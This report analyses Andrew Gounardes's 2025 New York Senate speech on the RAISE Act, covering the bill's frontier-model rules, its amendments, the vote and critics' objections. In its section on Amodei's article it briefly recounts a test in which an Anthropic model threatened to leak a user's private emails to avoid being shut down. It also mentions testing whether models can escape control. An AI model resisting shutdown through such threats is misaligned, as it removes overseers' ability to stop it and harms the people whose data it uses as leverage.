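# Andrew Gounardes's Speech on the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, June 2025

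## The bill and the Senate vote of 12 June 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful AI systems. It applies to companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models trained with computing power above a very high legal threshold. Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat who represents part of Brooklyn in the State Senate, introduced it in March 2025 as bill S6953. Alex Bores, a Democrat from Manhattan, sponsored the matching bill in the Assembly. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, as Gounardes announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The Senate and Assembly repealed that text in a 2026 amending bill and replaced it with a new one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

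The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1. Gounardes gave one speech of about 400 words to explain his yes vote. No other senator spoke on the bill that day, so his speech is the only statement of reasons for it in the Senate's floor record.

### What the bill required

Senators passed S6953B, or print B, the second amended version of the bill. The Senate adds a letter to a bill's number each time someone amends it. Print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (single arithmetical steps) and at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate that cost from average published cloud prices in the United States, counting only the final training run. The definition also covered models produced by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large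 model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the large model was itself a frontier model and the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million.

The duties applied to a "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Universities were exempt for academic research, and the bill covered only models whose development, deployment or operation had some connection to New York.

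Most of the bill's duties referred to "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm also had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. If a third person inflicted the harm, the developer was answerable only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the damage.

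Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put a written safety plan into effect. "Safety plan" is Gounardes's phrase; the bill's own term was "safety and security protocol". The developer had to describe in it:

- its protections against critical harm;
- its cybersecurity, including against sophisticated attackers;
- its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, including whether the model could escape its developer's control or help someone build another dangerous model.

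The developer also had to put named senior staff in charge of compliance. It had to publish the plan, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Those offices could ask for a fuller copy, from which the developer could withhold only what federal law required. The developer had to keep records of its tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

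In the bill, "deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as release to customers, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. On a plain reading, a developer that used a model only in-house for ordinary work would still have needed a plan.

The strongest provision, a single sentence separate from the paperwork requirements, barred a large developer from deploying any frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Print B did not define "unreasonable". The attorney general and the courts would have had to work out what it meant, presumably after a company had made its own judgment and deployed the model.

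Developers also had to review their plans every year to account for new model capabilities and changes in industry practice, and republish them after any material change. They had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the two state offices. Reportable incidents included any known critical harm, as well as certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These events were theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), unauthorised use, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The attorney general could sue for penalties, with a maximum of $10 million the first time a developer broke the law and $30 million after that, and could ask a court for an injunction. The act gave private citizens no right to sue under it.

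### What the June amendments took out

Some summaries of the bill are out of date. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site, still lists annual independent audits as a requirement, and other summaries still mention whistleblower protection. Both provisions were removed from the bill three days before the vote.

The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March, required each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material, and publish the resulting report with redactions. It barred developers from punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was complying with the law. Anyone setting out to train a model that would make them a large developer had to write a safety plan before training began.

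Gounardes's amendment of 3 June kept all of this, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Its largest change was to the fines. The first print had capped them at 5% of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones; the amendment replaced these percentages with the flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. This lowered the maximum fines for developers whose total computing cost was above $200 million and raised them for those below it, so the change favoured the biggest spenders. For a company that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million. The amendment also dropped an exemption for work under federal contracts that conflicted with the bill.

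The amendment of 9 June produced print B and made much deeper cuts. It removed the annual audit, the whistleblower section, the duty to plan before training, and a clause that let courts look through corporate structures set up to avoid liability. It also narrowed the definition of critical harm. Earlier prints had covered AI conduct with "limited" human intervention, but print B required that there be no meaningful human intervention. Earlier prints had also held a developer responsible for another person's act if the developer's activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely, a much looser test than the one the Senate passed. Print B strengthened the bill in a few places. It made a known critical harm reportable in its own right and restored the attorney general as a direct recipient of plans and incident reports.

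The remaining bill combined disclosure requirements with a deployment ban. Nobody outside the company would routinely check whether it followed its own plan, unless state officials asked to see the plan and pursued the matter. Gounardes evidently still wanted an outside check, because in May 2026 he introduced a separate bill on third-party verification of AI developers' compliance (New York State Senate, 2026).

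### From committee to final vote in one day

Until 12 June the bill sat in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. According to the history kept by PolicyRisk, another tracking site, the bill then left the committee, went to the Rules Committee, joined the list of bills ready for a final vote, passed the Senate, went to the Assembly and passed there too, all on that day. Plural Policy's *S 6953* has the same sequence. Neither lists a vote by the Internet and Technology Committee to approve the bill.

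This was an ordinary route for the last days of a session. Under the *Rules of the Senate of the State of New York*, all committee reports go to the Rules Committee after the first Friday in June, and that committee may also take a bill from any other committee. A bill normally spends a legislative day at each of two stages before third reading, when senators vote on passage, but the Rules Committee can skip those stages. Senators must still have the bill's final text for three legislative days before voting, unless the governor waives this requirement with a certificate of urgency. Print B, dated 9 June, seems to have only just met the requirement.

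The Senate's official transcript shows that the procedure drew little attention to any one bill. The Secretary read out the Rules Committee's report, a long list in which S6953B, the RAISE Act, came just after a Nassau County property-tax exemption. All the bills on it went directly to third reading, and senators accepted the report by voice vote. They then turned to the supplemental calendar, which listed the bills they had just received. The RAISE Act was the twenty-fourth of about ninety entries.

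Shelley Mayer, a Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, presided. The Secretary announced Calendar 1889 as a bill by Senator Gounardes to amend the General Business Law, without mentioning AI. Mayer had the Secretary read the last section, which sets the effective date, and call the roll. She then recognised Gounardes to explain his vote. He spoke about the dangers of the most advanced models, argued that their developers should have to plan for them, thanked the chamber for passing the bill, and voted yes. The Secretary announced that Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, had cast the only vote against.

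No member asked Gounardes a question, mostly for procedural reasons. Under the Senate's rules, the vote on a bill in this kind of reading comes immediately after third reading, without debate. A senator who wants a debate has to speak up before the vote and have the bill laid aside, which takes it out of the quick reading so that the chamber can return to it later. Nobody did that for the RAISE Act. Once the roll call had begun, senators could give only explanations of vote, which are statements of up to two minutes on the reasons for their own votes.

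### The Dunkirk loan

Later the same day Gounardes did face questions on a different bill. Calendar 1948 authorised a state loan to Dunkirk, a small city in far western New York that was weeks from defaulting on its debt. When the Secretary reached the bill, Andrew Lanza, a Republican, said "Lay it aside", and the presiding officer did so. The Senate returned to it after a long debate on prisons.

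George Borrello, the Republican whose district includes Dunkirk, then questioned Gounardes. He asked whether Gounardes had ever visited the city or spoken to its elected officials (he had done neither), and why he was carrying the bill. Gounardes answered that he was doing so at the governor's request, to prevent what he called the first municipal default in the state's history. Borrello pressed him on the loan's 7.5% interest rate and lack of new conditions, and on why the state would not impose a control board instead. When Borrello asked about a letter in which most of the city council rejected the loan, Gounardes said he had not known of it. The exchange, including Borrello's speeches, fills about thirty pages of transcript, compared with less than four for the RAISE Act. The loan passed 38 to 21.

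The Dunkirk bill is a useful comparison because it had the same sponsor and came up in the same chamber on the same day. A single call to lay it aside was enough to show what Gounardes knew about the bill, what he didn't know, and how he defended its weak points. Nobody questioned him in the same way about the RAISE Act, so the floor record doesn't show how he thought a company should decide that a risk is unreasonable, for example, or why the audit had been removed from the bill on Monday. Borrello was unlikely to ask, since he was one of the RAISE Act's co-sponsors.

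### How much the 58 votes reveal

A fast roll call, the Senate's default, is weak evidence of senators' opinions. The Secretary calls only five names, including the majority and minority leaders, unless five senators demand a full call. The Secretary then names those voting no, and in practice everyone else present counts as a yes. The tallies can be imprecise. Four bills before the RAISE Act, the Secretary announced a vote of 44 to 15 on a change to the Town Law, then corrected it to 43 to 16 and finally to 41 to 18. The rules also require senators to vote from their own seats only on the "controversial" calendar, where debated bills go.

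The margin was also ordinary. Many bills on the same list passed 59 to 0 or 58 to 1, including local tax exemptions and a town's plan to give up some parkland. The vote therefore doesn't show that 58 senators had read print B, let alone that they shared Gounardes's view of AI.

The Republican minority had easy ways to show any strong objection to the RAISE Act, but it used none of them. Senators could vote no in large numbers without a debate. The first bill on the supplemental calendar passed only 37 to 22, and others in the quick reading passed 38 to 21. Senators could also object aloud during a roll call. On a property-tax exemption in Rockland County, James Skoufis used his explanation of vote to warn of possible tax fraud and urge colleagues to vote no. Liz Krueger supported him, and nine senators voted against the bill.

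Co-sponsorship is better evidence of support than the vote, since a senator has to file a written request to join a bill. Twelve senators had joined Gounardes by print B. Two of them, Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were Republicans, and BillTrack50's longer list includes more Democrats. Some co-sponsors may have signed on when the bill still contained the audit and the whistleblower section.

Cooney does not appear to have publicly explained his vote against the RAISE Act. He said nothing on the bill that day, though he explained his vote for a Rochester schools measure four bills later and did the same on nursing homes and prison oversight. On 16 June, in *Senator Cooney Finishes The 2025 Senate Session Strong*, Cooney (2025) listed the bills he was proud of and those he was sorry to see stall, but mentioned neither the act nor his vote against it.

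## What Gounardes argued and whether his claims hold

### The speech

Gounardes began by limiting his subject to the most expensive AI systems, built with the most computing power, which he said have gone "far beyond our ability to fully understand" what they can do. According to the transcript published by the New York State Senate, he was not talking about people asking OpenAI's ChatGPT a question or using Google's Gemini assistant.

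Gounardes said that some of the world's leading computer scientists shared his view, as did some heads of the companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the technology. They warned that a technology that could transform humanity could also cause terrible destruction. Yet nothing required those companies to have a safety plan. The chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had called for such a requirement in the *New York Times* a week before. The RAISE Act would impose one, and would be the first law of its kind in the country. Gounardes said governments would need to take many more steps to make sure that AI was used for the public good and not to create chemical and biological weapons, "which this technology right now is fully capable of".

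The strongest version of this argument doesn't require a senator to have an opinion about where AI is heading. If the people who build a product say that they don't fully understand it and that it could do enormous harm, it seems reasonable to make them write down how they will test it and what they will do about the dangers. A written plan is a small expense for a company that has spent over $100 million on training, so the requirement could be worth having even if the danger turns out to be slight. But the argument works only if the builders really are saying this and no law already requires them to plan.

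Gounardes got one detail of his own bill wrong. He said it would make companies write safety plans "for the creation of their models". His amendment of 9 June had removed the requirement to write a plan before training, so the bill required one only before deployment.

### Chatbots and frontier models

A chatbot is a way of using a model, and companies often put their most capable models into their chatbots, so the line Gounardes drew between chatbots and frontier models doesn't really exist. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, OpenAI took extra precautions against weapons misuse with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its first model to set off its early warning for chemical and biological risk. All three came out within two months of the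 speech.

Launching a chatbot built on a new frontier model would have counted as deployment and triggered the bill's duties. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the bill covered. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model, so it is harder to tell whether a particular model passed the bill's threshold.

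Gounardes probably meant that the bill would leave ordinary use of chatbots alone, which is true, because its duties fell on developers, not their customers. His press release that day, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), made this less clear. In it, he compared AI to a car without seatbelts or airbags and asked why parents would let a child use it without safeguards. A child would normally use a frontier model only through a product like ChatGPT.

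### Warnings from scientists and company heads

Gounardes's claim here is well supported. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it too. Soon after the New York vote, Anthropic warned in a policy proposal that "a single catastrophic failure could halt progress for decades". The sum of money Gounardes mentioned was also about right. Bengio and colleagues say developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

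The warnings are about what could happen, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Gounardes's press release quoted the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on AI-enabled biological attacks and society losing control of AI. It left out that edition's account of the disagreement among experts, some of whom placed such risks decades away and others within a few years. A warning also isn't an endorsement of a particular law. The review by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendations. It describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

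### Existing requirements and the first state law

Gounardes was right about American law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the law and policy journal *Just Security* as saying that Congress had "yet to meaningfully regulate AI in the private sector". States had passed AI laws in areas such as hiring, housing and health care, but none required frontier developers to plan for catastrophes.

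However, many of the companies did have plans, which the press release acknowledged but the speech left out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies had followed Anthropic's safety policy with their own within months. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025.

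Under voluntary plans, each company decides how much to do. For example, companies differ in whether they report human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than without it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with reporting one. The other six included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company could also rewrite or drop its plan without breaking any law, and the bill would have changed that.

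When Gounardes spoke on 12 June 2025, European law did not yet require makers of the most powerful AI models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though American companies selling there knew that these duties were coming. The European Union's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but its rules for general-purpose models, which included these duties, took effect only on 2 August 2025, seven weeks after the speech. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from a British research institute, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

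Gounardes's claim that the RAISE Act, if enacted, would be the first law of its kind in the country was fair when he made it. But on 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Hochul signed the RAISE Act almost three months later. By then Gounardes's office was calling the act "nation-leading" in the announcement on the New York State Senate's site.

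### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's article, published on 5 June 2025, mainly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz reported that he called the proposal "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted Congress and the White House to set a national transparency standard instead. It would require frontier developers to publish on their websites how they test their models and plan to address the risks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025). This would have written into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did voluntarily. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Amodei didn't want to leave this voluntary because he thought the public shouldn't have to rely on hope.

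Gounardes's paraphrase of Amodei, that companies need the government to require a safety plan, is a little loose but fair, because a company can't publish its testing policy without having one. Amodei's first choice was a federal rule, though he accepted narrow state disclosure laws that the federal rule would override. He asked only for disclosure, while print B also banned deployment that posed an unreasonable risk.

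Amodei did not, however, ask for a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". He did write about shutting a model down, but as part of an example of bad behaviour in testing. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounts the internal experiment: to stop an operator from shutting it down, the company's latest model threatened to make a user's private emails public. Gounardes may have remembered the anecdote as a proposal.

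After describing the request, Gounardes told senators, "that's what we're doing with the RAISE Act today". But print B on the New York State Senate's site doesn't require companies to be able to shut a model down, so the contingency plan wasn't in the bill. The nearest provisions were the duty to put safeguards in place before deployment, the tests for whether a model could evade control, and the reporting of failed controls. An injunction might have forced a company to withdraw a model, but only after a lawsuit.

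Amodei later called for more than disclosure. In June 2026, he told ABC News that the government should be able, "in a narrow way", to block the deployment of unsafe technology (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). That position is closer to print B's deployment ban than anything in his 2025 article.

### Chemical and biological weapons in June 2025

The claim that AI was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons went well beyond the evidence. Someone still has to obtain materials and equipment and do skilled laboratory work, so the risk depends on how much a model helps and whom it helps.

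Gounardes was more careful in his press release than in his speech. He cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The version on the New York State Senate's site links to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI reported its safety tests of those models. OpenAI's finding was about helping experts with planning, and "on the cusp" means the model could not yet help novices. The finding also concerned biological threats, not chemical ones.

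He could have cited stronger evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help with weapons. In one of the tests behind that decision, described by the Future of Life Institute, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. These effects are large, but the groups were very small and nobody had to show that a plan would work.

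### Evidence from later trials

Models know a lot of relevant biology. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. It is harder to find out whether this knowledge would help a beginner make a weapon, because a realistic test could break national security laws or the treaties banning such weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. They have also studied chemical weapons less than biological ones, so there is less evidence for or against the part of Gounardes's claim about chemical weapons.

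AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of the tasks right, and those who also had AI got over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio; accuracy rose about three and a half times. Even with AI, the novices failed more than four-fifths of the tasks.

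The laboratory results are much less dramatic. The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), began on 26 June 2025, two weeks after the speech, so it is a good test of the words "right now". The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

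This doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More of the AI group's members also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

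Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much bigger effect, with 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group finishing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported more worrying results. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The fivefold figure doesn't contradict the Hong trial, because writing a workable procedure is a different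 skill from carrying it out. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

### The models of 2026

The models in the Hong trial are now more than a year old, and Anthropic's descriptions of its newer models are much closer to what Gounardes said. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model still couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. In June, Anthropic had said that this second judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

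These are a company's assessments of its own products, and outsiders have limited ways to check them. They also describe models without the protections most users encounter. Fable 5.2, the public version of the latest model, has safeguards against biological misuse, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

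Another recent result is weak evidence for the opposite view. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either a new model called Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support so firm a conclusion, because it was small, had one extreme result, included no laboratory work, and its findings weren't statistically significant.

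Trained scientists may be a more immediate concern than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The users included state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Such scientists already have the laboratory skills that most participants in the Hong trial lacked.

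## Objections to the bill and the replies

The Assembly passed the bill by a less lopsided vote than the Senate, where all 21 Republicans who voted supported it. *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading by Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, gives the Assembly vote as 119 to 22, with Democrats voting 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22. According to Plural Policy, the Assembly took up the Senate's text in place of Bores's matching bill, A6453B. Mowshowitz mentions a debate on the Assembly floor, but press coverage of the vote does not appear to have reported what members asked Bores or how he answered.

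The detailed case against the bill comes from letters, posts and articles. Trade groups and investors sent most of their letters between 12 May and 10 June 2025, and Gounardes made his largest cuts to the bill on 9 June, so several of their complaints were true of the first print but not of print B, the version that passed.

Both sides also repeated arguments about SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). Bores said in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* that he had narrowed and simplified that bill's approach. Unlike SB 1047, the New York bill didn't require a "kill switch" to deactivate a model, according to National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025), and it didn't cover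 companies that only built a product on someone else's frontier model.

### A state law or a federal one

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax bill. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, called the proposal "a 10-year regulatory vacuum" and argued that nobody could declare such a fast-changing technology safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. Hochul wrote to Senate leaders to oppose it. A Senate committee softened the text so that states could still regulate AI if they gave up federal broadband money (WRVO, *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, 2025). At the start of July the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Amodei later cited that vote while repeating that he would prefer one federal standard.

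That vote left New York free to act, but opponents still thought it shouldn't. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms, argued on its campaign page *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in regulating interstate commerce and that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to build AI consistently. In a joint memo published by the R Street Institute as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), nine signatories, mostly trade associations and think tanks, objected that New York would become the country's de facto AI regulator, with power over developers that had no direct business ties to the state.

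The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quotes Gounardes as saying that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Bores told WRVO that Congress hadn't done anything and that states could experiment in the meantime.

The memo's complaint about the bill's reach was fair at the time, because the first print had no clause limiting the bill to New York. Print B added one, but little changed in practice, because the bill still covered any model operating in the state. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) pointed out that the word "operating" would still have created a de facto national standard, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for one state.

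The patchwork argument depends on whether states' laws impose duties that a company can't meet at the same time. Print B and California's SB 53 both required published safety frameworks and incident reports, and a developer could have satisfied both by following the stricter rule on each point. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's final law harmonised with California's instead of adding to a patchwork, though by then the governor had negotiated changes to it.

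The law firm Burgher Gray makes a better argument for federal action in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). It noted that the state's attorney general would have no practical way to get records or penalties from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States, even if New Yorkers could use its model. American companies might then carry a burden that foreign rivals escaped.

The dispute continued into 2026. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced plans to spend millions of dollars against Bores's campaign for Congress. According to CNBC's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill* (2025), the group's leaders called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported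 that in June 2026 Trump was still urging Congress to override state rules, while Anthropic was asking it not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law. If New York had decided in 2025 to wait for Congress, it would still have been waiting in June 2026.

### Whether developers could follow "unreasonable risk"

The deployment ban drew the most criticism for vagueness. The libertarian Reason Foundation complained in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that legislators had given no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an "unreasonable risk", and had left nearly every important decision to the attorney general. The article is unreliable on other details. It puts the casualty threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100, and it describes the independent reviews that Gounardes had deleted as still part of the bill.

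Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar complaint on X after the vote. He wrote that some key definitions were so broad or unclear that companies would struggle to know how to comply, and that a developer with a deficient safety plan might get no chance to correct it before the state acted.

Bores answered Clark that only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and that adding a right to fix violations first would make it "effectively toothless". In his opinion article *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores defended the standard more fully, pointing out that New York already requires companies holding consumer data to maintain reasonable security, and that the attorney general has won lawsuits and settlements against companies that didn't. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney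 general interpreted "reasonable", a problem with many laws.

The comparison with data security shows that companies can work under such a standard, but it is less help in deciding what the standard means for AI. Data breaches are frequent, so a company can look at past cases and common practice. AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes to learn from. Print B also gave no agency the power to write detailed rules, so guidance would have come mainly from lawsuits. But Reason Foundation was wrong about who would make the final decision, because the attorney general could only sue and a court would decide the case.

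Bores also described the ban more narrowly than his own bill did. In the article he wrote that companies must not release models that "their own tests find" would unreasonably risk catastrophe, and both MultiState and Transformer described the ban in much the same way. A developer could follow that rule by reading its own results. But the ban in print B, on the New York State Senate's site, applied whenever deployment would create an unreasonable risk, whatever the company's tests had found, so a developer could have broken it in good faith. Adding a few words to the bill would have removed much of the uncertainty.

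In August 2025 the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), argued in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* that developers could follow such rules, since Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had voluntarily signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. They said the signatures exposed the claim that developers couldn't comply as "always a lie". The signatures are good evidence that large developers can accept written safety duties, but not that they could have predicted what a New York court would call unreasonable. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving several developers and several judges the same test results and seeing whether they agreed on what was unreasonable.

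Clark also worried that a broad definition of "safety incident" and a 72-hour deadline would lead to over-reporting and distract companies from serious problems. Bores replied that financial firms already report cyber incidents on the same timetable and that the bill asked only for a short initial report. The bill's wording mostly supports Bores. A model acting without a user's request, which seems to happen constantly with AI agents, counted as a safety incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The report needed only a date, a reason and a brief description, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a sample in two sentences.

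### Small firms, open models and the threat to leave

Opponents spent heavily to argue that the bill would crush startups. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill an eviction notice for the state's 9,000 AI startups. Clark warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies".

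The sponsors' first replies were not very good. In City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), Bores responded to the network's memo by attacking one of Andreessen Horowitz's hires, and Gounardes remarked that the biggest investors in AI had bankrolled Trump's campaign. Bores later gave a proper answer when he told Clark that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on the final training runs of frontier models.

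Print B of the bill supports Gounardes, apart from one complication about distilled models. The American Innovators Network said the $100 million threshold counted all the research a company ever did, so every startup would eventually qualify. The total did build up over time, but it didn't include research costs, and an ordinary startup would have had nothing to add to it because it trains no frontier models.

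The network also warned that a distilled model costing $5 million could bring a small company under the law. But the company would still have had to spend more than $100 million in total to count as a large developer. If it only distilled models, at $6 million each, it would have passed that total with its seventeenth.

The bill would therefore have covered very few companies. MultiState listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the likely ones. Mowshowitz, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, thought that only one model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by June 2025. "Smaller companies" could at most mean firms that may have few staff but aren't poor, such as Safe Superintelligence, which Transformer believed was doing large training runs without any revenue.

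Clark's objection to the fines was stronger. Print B set no lower maximum for paperwork violations, so one could have drawn a $10 million penalty. For a developer just over the threshold, that would be nearly a tenth of its spending on final training runs. But $10 million was the maximum, and print B, unlike the first print, required courts to base the amount on the severity of the violation. Bores called the suggestion that minor infractions would draw the largest fines "scaremongering".

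Compliance itself looked cheap relative to the cost of training a large model. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute opposed the bill in City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) and used several leading language models to estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. The method is rough, and the version of the bill he described still included audits. Even so, at $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000, just over half a percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

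In a letter of 29 May, published by Empire Report as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), investors argued that there were too few qualified AI auditors, so mandatory audits would cause bottlenecks and give an unproven industry power over product development. Gounardes removed the audit requirement eleven days later.

Opponents also argued that the bill was redundant because many developers already followed safety protocols. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would impose crushing costs. Bores replied that voluntary promises don't survive competition. If one company spends six months testing a model and a rival spends three, the rival launches first, and the careful company cuts its testing next time. He told Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that developers' behaviour hadn't matched their commitments and that the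 bill held them "to even less than what they promised".

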